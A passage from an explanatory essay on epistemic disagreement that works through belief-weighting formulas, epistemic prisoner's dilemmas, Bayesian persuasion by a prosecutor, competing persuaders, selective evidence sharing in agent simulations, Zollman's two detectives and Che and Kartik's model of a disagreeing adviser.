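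One formula removes the conflict. After each piece of news, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to the news, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Bob thought the cottage about twice as likely as Ann did, so his weight rises from 50% to 68%. The weighted average of 0.25 and 0.9 is then 0.69, the same as they get by compromising first. Staffel rejects the formula as a measure of expertise. If two forecasters with equally good records give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and it happens, the second immediately gets four times the weight of the first, even if the event has little to do with the question they are trying to answer.

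The same weights make more sense as the terms of a deal, and can suit that purpose even if they are a poor guide to who the expert is. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who know that they disagree and will jointly own a machine that acts for both, such as two nations with a powerful AI system or a couple with a household robot. An efficient policy leaves no way to benefit one party except at the other's expense. Critch proves that any such policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must shift priority over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Both parties can accept this in advance because each expects to be the better predictor.

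### The two doctors

Ann and Bob's dilemma treats beliefs as things people can choose. The forum user MBlume (2009), in *The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a version in which beliefs stay fixed and people choose between actions. Two doctors face an epidemic in their village. One is more than 99% sure that it is malaria, and the other is just as sure that it is bird flu. An authority whom both trust knows the answer, but before revealing it he takes them into separate rooms. There he offers each doctor either 5,000 doses of medicine for the disease that doctor believes it is or 10,000 doses for the other disease.

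The table shows how many useful doses the village gets if the first doctor is right.

| | Second takes 10,000 malaria doses | Second takes 5,000 bird flu doses |
|---|---|---|
| **First takes 10,000 bird flu doses** | 10,000 | 0 |
| **First takes 5,000 malaria doses** | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The first doctor expects to add 5,000 useful doses by taking the malaria medicine, whatever her colleague does. Her colleague reasons the same way about bird flu, so the village ends up with 5,000 useful doses. If each had taken the medicine they thought worthless, the village would have had 10,000 useful doses, whichever doctor was right. Both doctors want only to cure the villagers, and once her colleague learns that the disease was malaria, he will be glad that she ignored him.

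MBlume thinks rational people should cooperate here, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. But according to LessWrong's short reference entry, *Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, under game theory both doctors should defect unless each takes the other's opinion into account or they know that their choices are correlated. Some readers of the original post said they would defect. One would talk the colleague into cooperating and then take the malaria medicine anyway, arguing that people can act only on the information they have. This is a sound argument for a doctor who really is 99% sure, so the other doctor shouldn't rely on her promise to cooperate.

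Other readers doubted that the first doctor could still be 99% sure. If the two doctors are equally good at diagnosis, each should now be about 50% confident. The first doctor then expects 5,000 useful doses from taking the bird flu medicine and only 2,500 from taking the malaria medicine, so she cooperates without needing any agreement. The dilemma exists only while each doctor is more than two-thirds confident, so one reader was mistaken in thinking it would remain at 50% with all the payoffs halved.

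Both doctors could be rational, as another reader shows, although MBlume assumes that one of them is not. Suppose each has strong evidence for a different diagnosis, and equally strong evidence, which the other hasn't seen, that the other is incompetent. By the reader's figures, each remains about 99.5% sure after hearing the other's diagnosis. By bad luck, one doctor got misleading test results and both heard misleading reports about each other. In that case they should compare their evidence before choosing any medicine.

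The number of doses the village needs also matters. If it needs 8,000, then 10,000 are as good as 15,000. Neither doctor gains by breaking an agreement to cooperate, so an honest conversation would be enough for them to cooperate.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, give a reason to be wary of bargains between people who disagree about facts. If people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken, whereas people who trade because their tastes differ can both be right. They propose that a trade should count as an improvement only if everyone wants it and everyone would gain under some shared belief. The doctors' bargain passes this test because it doubles the supply of useful medicine under any belief about the disease. Ann and Bob's compromise also passes, because it improves their total score whether or not the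 novelist finishes. A bet between them would fail, because at any shared probability one person's expected gain is the other's expected loss.

### Trading precautions

In an epistemic trade, two people who can't settle a disagreement each act on the other's view, because each finds the other's precautions easier to take. The original example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice thinks the virus spreads mainly through the air, and her friend Bob thinks it spreads mainly on surfaces. Alice manages to wear a mask properly on only about 70% of the occasions she considers dangerous, but she doesn't mind washing her hands. Bob finds masks easy and hand-washing a burden. The proposed trade is for Alice to wash her hands as if Bob were right, and for Bob to wear a mask as if Alice were right.

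The argument assumes that Alice and Bob are peers on the question, share an aim and care about it roughly equally, have different causal accounts of how to achieve it, and face different costs. It also assumes that they can't merge their beliefs without great effort, if at all, but that each can easily learn to act on the other's account. The peer assumption is hard to combine with the assumption that they can't easily merge their beliefs. If being peers means that each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, Alice already has a reason to move her credence to 50%.

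To see whether the trade adds anything, suppose that each of them would lose 100 points if infected, that only one of the two routes is real, and that the right precaution removes the risk. Alice is 95% sure the route is airborne. She loses 60 points if she wears a mask and 10 if she washes her hands. Bob's credences and losses are the reverse. The table shows how much better off Alice expects to be than if she took no precautions.

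| Alice's precautions | If she is 95% sure of the airborne route | If she gives each route 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | 35 | −10 |
| Hand-washing | −5 | 40 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |

Given her own credence, Alice should wear masks, and she would lose 40 points by swapping. Nothing Bob does can make up for that, because in the original example the two live too far apart to infect each other and each cares only about their own risk. Swapping makes sense for Alice only if she gives Bob's view at least 40% weight here, but then she should wash her hands whether or not Bob wears a mask. As one reply to the proposal points out, if each gives both accounts 50%, they arrive at the same actions without a trade.

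A possible defence of requiring a willing partner is that it makes it harder for people to adopt whichever view is convenient. If everyone could adopt any peer's view unilaterally, they might all choose the one with the easiest precautions and take too many risks. But equal weighting also prevents this, because the weight a view receives doesn't depend on how convenient it is.

Trade becomes more useful when each person's precautions protect both. Suppose Alice and Bob share an office, where an air filter would protect both against the airborne route and regular cleaning against the other. Running the filter would take 60 points from Alice or 10 from Bob, and cleaning would take 10 from Alice or 60 from Bob. If each follows their own view, Alice runs the filter and Bob cleans. Alice expects to gain 95 points from the filter and 5 from Bob's cleaning, and loses 60 by running the filter, for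 a total of 40. If they swap jobs, they get the same protection and each loses only 10, so each expects 90. The swap benefits both whatever they believe about the virus, so neither has to change their mind.

But both Alice and Bob have a reason to break the bargain. Alice thinks cleaning is nearly useless, so if she skips it she saves 10 points and expects to lose only 5. Bob thinks the same about the filter. If they had both moved to 50%, each would value the precaution they had promised at 50 points and wouldn't want to skip it. Changing their minds is therefore still the better solution for people who can do it, and trade is an alternative for those who can't.

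### What would make an agreement hold

In a stag hunt, each person will cooperate if assured that the other will. According to the 2020 reply to Zollman, for this to be true of Ann, she would have to prefer moving her credence once Bob had moved his, even though she expects her new credence to be less accurate than her old one. *Kevin Zollman on game theory and epistemology* interprets such preferences as a kind of epistemic trust. But an agent who has them no longer cares only about accuracy, since she also cares about returning a favour.

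A binding contract works for agents who care only about accuracy, as long as it covers something others can observe. Ann could sign a joint forecast of 0.425 and still believe 0.1 without Bob knowing. The office chores and the doctors' medicines are easier to check. It may be enough for just one doctor to be able to bind herself. A reader of MBlume's post suggests she announce that she will take the 10,000 doses her colleague wants and destroy them unless he brings 10,000 doses that she wants to exchange. If he believes her, he can no longer hope for 15,000 useful doses and has to choose between 10,000 and 5,000. Truth-seeking agents can also threaten to withhold evidence, as Zollman suggests for two detectives who each decide which suspects to investigate.

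Repetition can replace a contract if each party will stop cooperating for good once the other has cheated. A doctor who cheats gains 5,000 useful doses now and loses 5,000 in every later epidemic, so cooperating is worthwhile if she expects at least one more epidemic on average. This requires a chance of at least one half that each epidemic will be followed by another. The required chance is one third for Ann and Bob, if they will have similar disagreements in future, and one in eleven in the shared office. The parties must not know which round will be the last. If the doctors knew there would be exactly three rounds, both would defect in the third because they would have no future cooperation to lose, and the same would then be true in the second round and the first. One of MBlume's readers would cooperate in this case because three rounds of 10,000 doses are better than 15,000 followed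 by two rounds of 5,000, but this overlooks the incentive to defect in the last round. The doctors also need new diseases to disagree about, since the authority reveals the answer after each round.

Ann and Bob can risk less by moving in small steps. If each moves by 0.05, Ann expects to lose 0.0025 from her own step and gain 0.0625 from Bob's. If one stops, the other can stop too, having lost very little. But this too requires that each can see whether the other has moved.

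Carole, their head of department, could solve both the bargaining problem and the enforcement problem by announcing that she will act on the average of their figures. Ann and Bob would no longer have to choose a compromise or trust each other to keep it. But each wants Carole's figure to be accurate, and they still disagree about which figure is accurate. If Bob reports 0.75, Ann can bring the average closer to her own 0.1 by reporting 0. If Ann reports 0, Bob can bring it closer to 0.75 by reporting 1. Carole then gets an average of 0.5, the same figure she would get from any two people who disagreed strongly enough. To get 0.425, the average of their actual credences, she would have to use credences that Ann and Bob had stated before they knew what she would do with them.

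## How persuasion differs from joint inquiry

If Carole averages the two figures, Ann reports 0 although she believes 0.1. She wants Carole's figure to be accurate, but she chooses her words to push it down, regardless of what Bob knows. This is persuasion, communication chosen to move another person's belief or decision in a fixed direction. Little's (2023) overview of formal models uses the word for any attempt to make someone's beliefs or behaviour "more favorable". In a joint inquiry, people instead say whatever will make the participants' beliefs more accurate, whichever way those beliefs move.

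### Types of dialogue

The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published an influential classification of dialogues in 1995. They define each type by its starting point, the participants' shared aim and each participant's own aim. *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?* (Cogan, Parsons and McBurney, 2005) summarizes the six types. In four of them, people seek information from someone they think has it, bargain over a scarce resource, deliberate about what to do, or quarrel as a substitute for fighting. The other two are persuasion and inquiry.

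| | Persuasion | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | A conflict of opinion | Nobody knows the answer |
| **Shared aim** | To resolve the conflict | To gain knowledge and agree |
| **Individual aim** | To convince the other | To find a proof or destroy one |

Ann and Bob fit neither column, because they start from a conflict of opinion, as in persuasion, but have the aims of inquirers. Cogan and colleagues find similar gaps in the scheme. On a strict reading, someone who already believes a claim can only try to persuade others of it, but she may just want to check it with a colleague. Cogan and colleagues add a "verification" dialogue for this case. They also drop the requirement that both sides want the conflict resolved, since someone can be drawn into an argument without wanting to resolve it, for example with an evangelist at the door.

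In *Efficiency in Persuasion Dialogues*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bench-Capon (2012) give less weight to the starting point and more to what the speaker may leave out. In open persuasion, the persuader tells the whole truth. In partial persuasion, she says only true things but can omit those that would damage her case. Open persuasion about a matter of fact is then an inquiry that one participant begins with an opinion. By this test, Ann and Bob can conduct an inquiry despite disagreeing, as long as neither holds anything back.

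In one example, Bert is standing outside a burger restaurant and Wilma recommends a Thai one. She tells him it is cheap but a walk away. When Bert asks about the burgers, she says the Thai food is good and the burgers are not. Bert cares most about quality, so nothing else he could learn, such as which restaurant has a licence to serve alcohol, would change his choice. He therefore agrees without asking more. A salesperson for the Thai restaurant would leave out the walk and would stop as soon as Bert agreed, even if more information could change his mind.

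### How an inquiry dialogue works

In *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter (2009) define an exact procedure for inquiry between two software agents. Each agent holds facts and rules, ranked by how much it trusts them. An argument is a consistent set of these beliefs that implies a claim and includes no belief the claim doesn't need. The agents take turns, and on each turn an agent can open a dialogue on a topic, assert an argument, or propose to close the dialogue. A dialogue ends only when both agents propose to close it on consecutive turns, so either can keep it going if it has something to add. Whatever an agent asserts becomes public, and the other can use it in its own arguments.

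In one of their examples, which deliberately simplifies the medicine, a surgeon must decide whether a patient with breast pain needs a mammogram. The patient's agent knows that she has pain, that it does not follow her monthly cycle, and that she is pregnant. The surgeon's agent knows two rules: non-cyclical pain is a reason for a mammogram, and pregnancy is a reason against one. Neither agent can build an argument for or against a mammogram on its own, because one has only facts and the other only rules.

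The surgeon's agent raises the question of whether to recommend a mammogram, then opens a smaller dialogue about the rule on pain. The patient's agent supplies the two facts the rule needs, and the surgeon's agent uses them to argue for the mammogram. It then opens another dialogue about the rule on pregnancy. The patient's agent reports the pregnancy, and the surgeon's agent argues against the mammogram. An argument is only as strong as its least trusted belief, and by that measure the argument against the mammogram is stronger. After 17 moves, both agents close the dialogue without recommending one.

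The surgeon's agent found the argument for the mammogram and then looked for the one that defeated it, though the rules of the dialogue didn't require this. An agent may always propose to close the dialogue, so one that wanted the mammogram could have stopped after the first argument. The patient's agent would not have objected, because it did not know that pregnancy mattered. The agents were inquirers because of their strategy. They asserted every relevant argument they could build, then opened every relevant rule they knew, and closed only when they had nothing left. Black and Hunter observe that a well-known system for persuasion dialogues produces very similar exchanges, and that the difference lies in how the participants choose among the legal moves.

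They prove that a dialogue between agents following this strategy always ends, because each agent has finitely many beliefs and cannot repeat a move. They also prove that any argument that survives the dialogue would survive if a single agent held both sets of beliefs, and that the dialogue will uphold the argument under discussion if it would survive on those combined beliefs. So the agents do as well as if they had pooled everything, while sharing only what bears on the question. This is useful when medical records are private or too large to send. It also handles a kind of evidence that an exchange of credences fails on, where each person's part means little without the other's.

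The standard of success here is the two agents' combined beliefs, which may be false. Black and Hunter also point out that combining beliefs is ideal only if the agents are equally expert. When a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, the better benchmark may be what the consultant would have concluded alone.

### The prosecutor's investigation

A persuader can do well even when the judge reasons perfectly and knows his goal and his method. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and regards a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a credence of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to question,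 and must report the full result.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of them. The prosecutor can raise that to 60% with a less informative test. He wants all 30 guilty defendants to fail the test, since each of them makes a failure look more incriminating. He also wants as many innocent defendants as possible to fail, but if more than 30 of them do, most of those who fail will be innocent and the judge will acquit everyone. So he chooses a test that every guilty defendant fails and that an innocent defendant fails with probability 30/70, or 3/7.

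A defendant who passes is certainly innocent. One who fails is guilty with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 defendants in every 100, and half of them are innocent.

No other test would produce a higher conviction rate. A rational judge's credence can go up or down, but over all possible results it must average 0.3, where it started. She convicts only when her credence is at least 0.5, so if she convicts a share r of defendants, 0.5r cannot exceed 0.3, and r cannot exceed 0.6.

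The judge is right about the 40 defendants she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, or 70% of the time. She would have been right just as often by acquitting everyone without any evidence. Compared with that, the test replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. It does make her beliefs more accurate, raising her expected Brier score from −0.21 to −0.15, because it identifies 40 defendants as innocent. But she would have acquitted them anyway, so this knowledge doesn't improve her verdicts. An inquirer would have chosen the fully informative test, which raises the score to 0 and makes every verdict correct.

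The prosecutor and the inquirer also differ in when they stop. When the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, the next piece of evidence could easily change the verdict. An inquirer would therefore carry on, while the prosecutor stops to avoid losing the conviction.

A duty to disclose does not solve this problem. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must hand over material evidence favourable to the accused. The prosecutor in the example complies fully, but he still has an advantage because he chooses what to find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he would do no better if he could withhold results, provided the judge knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he reports. He also would not gain more under any other arrangement for communicating with her, including one that let him lie freely.

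The prosecutor needs to know the judge well. If she insists on being 90% sure, his best test yields convictions in a third of cases, only slightly more than full disclosure would. By her own weighing of wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals, she is still no better off than if she had acquitted everyone. Robertson finds that the prosecutor can benefit from persuasion even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, but only if he does not underestimate that aversion. If he designs the test for a judge who convicts at 50% and meets one who requires 90%, he gets no convictions.

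A mistake about the prior can be just as damaging. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The prior could be as low as 0.2, if the judge was only 50% sure of guilt in every conviction and certain of innocence in every acquittal, or close to 0.7, if she was certain of guilt in every conviction and nearly 50% sure of it in every acquittal. The test designed for a prior of 0.3 produces no convictions if the prior is actually 0.29, because a failed test then leaves the judge just below 0.5. A prosecutor who is unsure of the prior therefore has a reason to choose a test that fewer innocent people fail, which gives the judge more information.

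### Persuaders who want the same thing

The prosecutor and the judge want different verdicts. If two people instead want the same decision in every possible state of the world and differ only in their priors, neither has reason to fear the other seeing complete evidence, because it would lead the other to the decision both consider right.

But evidence usually arrives gradually. In *Strategic Research Funding*, Escudé and Sinander (2019) study a planner who decides how long to fund climate research while the public decides, from moment to moment, whether to act on it. In one version of their example, both think action is worthwhile once they believe the probability that human activity is changing the climate is at least 1/3. The public starts out more sceptical, so its estimate reaches 1/3, and it begins to act, only when the planner's estimate has reached 2/3. If the planner stops the research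 then, she can expect a payoff of 1/2 at every moment from then on. If she continues until the truth is known, she can eventually expect 2/3, but the next findings may be discouraging and halt the action for a while.

Escudé and Sinander prove that, as long as the preferences the two parties share make information valuable, a sufficiently patient planner funds research until everything is known, whatever their priors. An impatient planner stops earlier, so impatience can turn an inquirer into a persuader. If Carole leans slightly against the advance and there is time for only one more telephone call, Ann may prefer that nobody makes it, because she expects that a little good news would change Carole's mind without coming close to changing Ann's.

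### What a second persuader changes

Suppose that the defence can order tests too. The prosecutor's test has left the judge with a 0.5 probability of guilt and ready to convict. The defence loses nothing by ordering another test that separates the guilty from the innocent, and half of these defendants would then be acquitted. If the judge were instead at 0.2 and ready to acquit, the prosecutor would want such a test. One side or the other wants more evidence until the judge knows the truth. Without trying to, two persuaders with opposite aims therefore inform her as fully as an inquirer would.

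This argument relies on each side being able to order any test it likes, including one that builds on the other side's. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that more competition tends to produce more information in that setting. Their later paper, *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), finds that the effect is ambiguous in general. It identifies the condition that guarantees competing persuaders reveal no less than they would if they colluded. Roughly, whatever the others reveal, each persuader must be able to bring about any possible outcome that is more informative.

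The condition fails when one side holds evidence that the other cannot supply. Suppose Bob, who wants the advance paid, is the only one who knows how many pages the plot still needs. The number is alarmingly high, so he keeps it to himself. Without it, Carole can do little with Ann's count of the pages already written. Having two persuaders does not help Carole unless she infers from Bob's silence that the number is high.

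Competition also doesn't lead persuaders to reveal more if they are on the same side. If the police want a conviction as much as the prosecutor does, they have no reason to improve on his test. Competition has an intermediate effect when rivals each describe only their own merits. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models several people competing for one client. Each reveals more as the number of competitors grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many.

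The theory has some experimental support. Wu and Ye (2021), in a paper also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, compared a single persuader with two competing ones who revealed information in turn. The single persuaders chose noisy tests, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict, and the people they were trying to persuade followed their suggestions. Together, the two competitors revealed more information than a single persuader did.

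### True evidence, selectively shared

People can mislead each other without wanting any particular outcome. In conversation, most people give only their best reason, not everything they know. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, simulated how this habit affects a group.

In one set of runs, 50 agents all gave a claim a prior of about 0.3. Each started with one randomly chosen piece of true evidence and could pass evidence to everyone else. The agents updated by Bayes' rule and interpreted evidence in the same way, so any two with the same evidence had the same credence. When they passed on items at random, all the evidence eventually circulated and they converged. They also converged, more slowly, when they mostly passed on whatever they had heard last. But when each passed on only the item that most strongly supported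 its current view, the group never converged, because agents kept repeating the best argument for the side they leaned towards and the weaker evidence stopped circulating.

No agent was stubborn, distrusted the others or avoided those who disagreed. The result comes from a few illustrative runs, and it depends on agents taking each item at face value, whereas a careful listener would ask what else the sender might know. Even so, it undermines the idea that honesty and good reasoning are enough for a group to reach agreement, because the participants also have to share the less impressive things they know.

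Agents can agree without having pooled their evidence. Suppose three analysts start at even odds on a claim. All of them know one fact that multiplies the odds by four, and each also knows a different fact that halves them. Each analyst therefore holds odds of 2 to 1, a credence of 2/3. If they meet and each gives the best reason for that view, all three mention the same fact, find that they agree, and stop there. If they had shared everything, they would have multiplied the odds by four and halved them three times, for odds of 1 to 2 and a credence of 1/3. Although each analyst spoke truthfully and sincerely, they agreed on a conclusion that their combined evidence counts against. Black and Hunter's strategy would have required them to assert the other three facts before closing the dialogue.

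### Whether taking sides can help

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that persuasion can contribute to inquiry. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they propose that human reasoning evolved for argument, to produce reasons that convince others and to evaluate the reasons others offer. On this view, people are biased and rather lazy when they look for reasons for their own opinions because they can leave it to their opponents, who are good at it, to find the flaws. A group that disagrees therefore divides the work, with each member making the best case for one side and scrutinizing the other members' cases.

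Two experiments fit this account. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and must choose which ones to turn over to test a rule about what is on the two sides. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to students in 1998, about 10% of those working alone solved it, compared with about 75% of groups. In a 2016 study by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, participants gave reasons for their answers to logic problems and later evaluated reasons presented as another participant's, some of which were their own. Of the people who did not notice, more than half rejected their own arguments, more often when the arguments were bad.

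The selection task, though, is a favourable case. Once someone in the group sees the answer, she can demonstrate it and the others can check each step, which isn't possible for a question like whether a novelist will finish his series. The students also had no stake in a particular answer and were free to change their minds, so they were engaged in joint inquiry even when they argued for different sides. Their success is weak evidence about how debate works when the debaters are paid to win.

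Mercier and Sperber expect reasoning to go wrong when nobody disagrees, because like-minded people give each other more reasons for what they already think. Groups do often move further in the direction they were already leaning, but this is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it seems. Assaad and colleagues reproduced the shift in 800 simulation runs with rational agents, where the possible evidence for and against the claim was balanced by design. If the facts in a particular case favour one side, so will the evidence each member starts with and most of what they hear from the others. To tell whether a group has moved for good reasons, one has to check whether its members also brought up the evidence against their view.

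Taking sides is therefore much easier to justify when people are finding arguments than when they are deciding which ones to pass on. A wish to persuade may make people search harder, and a biased search does little harm if somebody else searches in the other direction and both report everything they find. The experiment by Lind, Thibaut and Walker showed that advocates left to themselves do not report everything. Carole could ask Ann to build the case against the novelist and Bob the case for him, on condition that both hand over all their notes. The prosecutor also handed over everything, so she should not rely on disclosure alone but should let each of them order inquiries that the other would rather avoid.

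## Dividing the work of investigation between agents who disagree

If both sides of a dispute can order any inquiry they like, they should eventually find the truth. But investigators seldom have time for every inquiry, and people who disagree about the facts often disagree about what is worth investigating. Zollman shows that in that situation, two truth-seeking agents can end up with worse evidence than they could have had, even if they share everything they find.

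### What a single investigator should look into

Diego, a detective, suspects two gangs, the northern Neerdowells and the southern Sleazeballs, of a string of robberies. One, both or neither may be guilty. He puts the probability of guilt at 0.1 for the northern gang and 0.5 for the southern one. He has time to investigate only one gang, and he knows the northern one better, so his findings about it would be more reliable. He cares only about the accuracy of his credences, which he measures by adding up his Brier scores for the two gangs.

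Before investigating, he expects to score −0.09 on the northern gang and −0.25 on the southern one. Suppose his findings would be wrong 19% of the time about the northern gang and 20% about the southern. Evidence against the southern gang would move his credence from 0.5 to 0.8, and evidence in its favour would move it to 0.2, for an expected improvement of 0.09. Evidence against the northern gang would move his credence only from 0.1 to 0.32, and evidence in its favour would move it to 0.03, for an expected improvement of less than 0.02. He should investigate the southern gang, although he is slightly less reliable there, because he has more to learn about it.

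A large enough difference in reliability reverses the choice. If Diego's findings about the southern gang were wrong 30% of the time, investigating that gang would improve his score by only 0.04. Investigating the northern gang would improve it by 0.054 if his findings there were wrong 5% of the time, but by only 0.035 if they were wrong 10% of the time, so he should switch only in the first case. In Zollman's comparison, someone confident that the temperature has hardly changed in the last hour has no reason to check the thermometer, however accurate it is.

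### Two detectives who share everything

Now Emilia, a detective from the south of the city, joins the case. Mirroring Diego, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.1 for the southern gang, which she knows well, and 0.5 for the northern. Each detective has an error rate of 0.19 on the familiar gang and 0.2 on the other. They agree about these error rates but have given up trying to change each other's minds about the gangs. Each picks one gang to investigate, then they share their findings and update separately. In each cell of the table, the first number is Diego's expected score and the second is Emilia's.

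| | Emilia investigates the southern gang | Emilia investigates the northern gang |
|---|---|---|
| **Diego investigates the northern gang** | −0.227, −0.227 | −0.304, −0.204 |
| **Diego investigates the southern gang** | −0.204, −0.304 | −0.235, −0.235 |

Diego scores better by investigating the southern gang, whatever Emilia does, and Emilia scores better by investigating the northern one. So each investigates the unfamiliar gang and scores −0.235, although each would score −0.227 if both investigated the gang they know. This prisoner's dilemma arises because each detective would rather have two findings about the gang they are less sure about than one about each gang. If Emilia is already investigating the southern gang, a second finding about it improves Diego's score by 0.040, while a first finding about the northern gang improves it by only 0.017. They lose little in this case because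 they are almost as reliable on the unfamiliar gang as on the familiar one.

Other error rates produce different games. The table gives Diego's scores, and Emilia's are symmetrical.

| Error rate on unfamiliar gang | Error rate on familiar gang | Each takes the familiar gang | Both take the southern gang | Both take the northern gang | Each takes the unfamiliar gang | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
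| 0.2 | 0.075 | −0.116 | −0.150 | −0.282 | −0.235 | Stag hunt |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.019 | −0.100 | −0.258 | −0.235 | Coordination |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.145 | −0.179 | −0.303 | −0.329 | No conflict |

When Emilia's error rate on the southern gang falls to 0.075, Diego can learn most of what he wants to know from her finding alone, so he is free to investigate the northern gang. But if he expects her to go north, he has to investigate the southern gang himself, because nobody else will. The game becomes a stag hunt, and Diego should investigate the northern gang, which he knows better, only if he is more than 58% sure that Emilia will investigate the southern one. At an error rate of 0.01, the required confidence drops to 22%, and their only problem is to avoid each investigating the unfamiliar gang. In the last row, the detectives are so unreliable on the unfamiliar gang that each prefers the familiar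 one whatever the other does.

The problem remains even if the detectives care about each other's accuracy. Zollman finds that all four games still occur when each wants the highest total score for the pair. With the error rates of the original dilemma, Diego expects a total of −0.668 if each takes the familiar gang, −0.649 if both take the southern gang and −0.691 if each takes the unfamiliar one. He thinks Emilia is much too sure that the southern gang is innocent, so he expects a second finding about it to help her too. He calculates that if he joins her in the south, she gains 0.093 on the southern gang and loses 0.096 on the northern, a net loss of only 0.003. Like Ann and Bob when they refuse to compromise, he breaks the bargain partly for what he considers the other's benefit.

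### Withholding evidence as a threat

Zollman suggests that the detectives could agree to share evidence only with a partner who has investigated the familiar gang. If Diego then goes south while Emilia keeps to the agreement, he has only his own finding and scores −0.25, which is worse than the −0.227 he gets by cooperating. The threat of withholding evidence therefore leaves both of them with better evidence.

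It is easy to check whether a detective has kept the agreement, at least if the evidence is verifiable, because handing over a file on the northern gang proves he investigated it. But the threat only turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. If Diego expects Emilia to break the agreement, he should break it too, since he would score −0.304 by keeping it and −0.25 by breaking it. Keeping it is the better choice only if he is more than about 71% sure that she will keep it.

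Emilia also probably wouldn't carry out the threat. Suppose she investigates the southern gang as agreed and finds that Diego has broken the agreement by investigating it too. If they refuse to exchange files, she scores −0.32. If they exchange them, she scores −0.30, and Diego's score rises from −0.25 to −0.204. Both gain if she forgives the breach, and Diego can foresee this when he decides where to investigate. If Emilia cared about Diego's accuracy, she would find it even harder to refuse him. The remedy therefore works only if something commits Emilia to carrying out the threat, such as a police department rule or a reputation she wants to protect.

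### An adviser who disagrees

Emilia can see from the file which gang Diego investigated, but effort is harder to observe. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies a decision maker who relies on an adviser for evidence and can neither observe the adviser's effort nor pay for it. The two have the same preferences, so they would make the same decision if they knew the truth. They differ only in their priors, and each knows the other's.

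For example, suppose a general has to decide how many troops to send. She expects to need 20,000, while her adviser expects her to need 24,000. They are equally unsure, each with a standard deviation of 4,000. Both want her to send the right number, and the loss for each is the square of the error in thousands of troops.

The adviser first decides how hard to investigate. More effort is more burdensome for him but makes him more likely to obtain a report, which gives the right number plus some random error. He can then show the general the report or tell her that he found nothing, but he can't forge a report. Finally, she decides. If the report's error also has a standard deviation of 4,000, each of them moves halfway from their prior to the reported figure. Any report therefore halves their disagreement, from 4,000 to 2,000.

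An adviser who shared the general's prior would investigate only to reduce uncertainty. A report halves the variance from 16 to 8, so he would gain 8 points from it. The adviser who expects 24,000 has a further motive, which Che and Kartik call persuasion. Without a report, the general will send 4,000 fewer troops than he thinks best, and he loses 16 points. With one, he expects her to send only 2,000 fewer, and he loses 4. A report is therefore worth 20 points to him, 8 from reduced uncertainty and 12 from persuasion, even if she automatically sees whatever he finds. The general expects the report to give a figure of about 20,000 and bring him closer to her, so each thinks the evidence will persuade the other.

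If only the adviser sees the report, he will sometimes hide it. Suppose the general would send 20,000 if she heard nothing. If the report says 16,000, seeing it would make her send 18,000, but the adviser would want 20,000, so he keeps quiet. If the report says 8,000, she would send 14,000 and he would want 16,000. He shows it to her because 14,000 is closer to what he wants than the 20,000 she would otherwise send.

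The general knows this, so when the adviser is silent, she suspects he may be hiding a low figure. If she thinks he had an even chance of obtaining a report, she responds to silence by sending about 19,400. He then withholds reports between roughly 10,800 and 18,800, which she expects to be 37% of those he obtains. Che and Kartik call her response prejudice, though it is a rational inference. It hurts the adviser when he has found nothing, because she moves even further from the number he wants. This gives him another reason to find something he can show, and adds at least 5 points to the value of a report.

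So an adviser who disagrees more works harder but conceals more. If effort were fixed, the general would do best with an adviser who shared her prior, but Che and Kartik prove that when the adviser chooses how hard to work, some difference of opinion is always better than none. For small differences, the additional incentive to investigate grows with the square of the difference, while the loss from hidden reports grows roughly with its cube, because both the range of hidden reports and the resulting errors shrink with the difference. Halving a small difference cuts the benefit to about a quarter and the loss to about an eighth, so the benefit exceeds the loss when the difference is small enough. This argument doesn't show how large the best difference is, which depends on how precise the reports are and how burdensome effort is.

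The result depends on a difference in beliefs. An adviser who shares the general's beliefs but likes large armies has no reason to think that the evidence will, on average, make her send more troops. If the general saw everything he found, he would work no harder than an adviser who agreed with her completely. But a preference can help if it opposes the adviser's opinion. If he expects that 24,000 troops will be needed but would always rather send 2,000 fewer than are needed, he and the general will want the same number after any report. He then has no reason to hide evidence, and a report is still worth 12 points to him, compared with 8 for the like-minded adviser.

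In a 2007 draft, Che and Kartik also consider advisers who share the decision maker's prior but overestimate the precision of their own findings. Such an adviser works harder because he thinks his findings are more informative. He also discloses all of them, because he wants the decision maker to react to each one more strongly than she does. Among advisers who differ only in confidence, she should choose the one who thinks his reports are infallible. If she knows how reliable the reports really are, she can discount them herself.

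### Why the general should keep the decision

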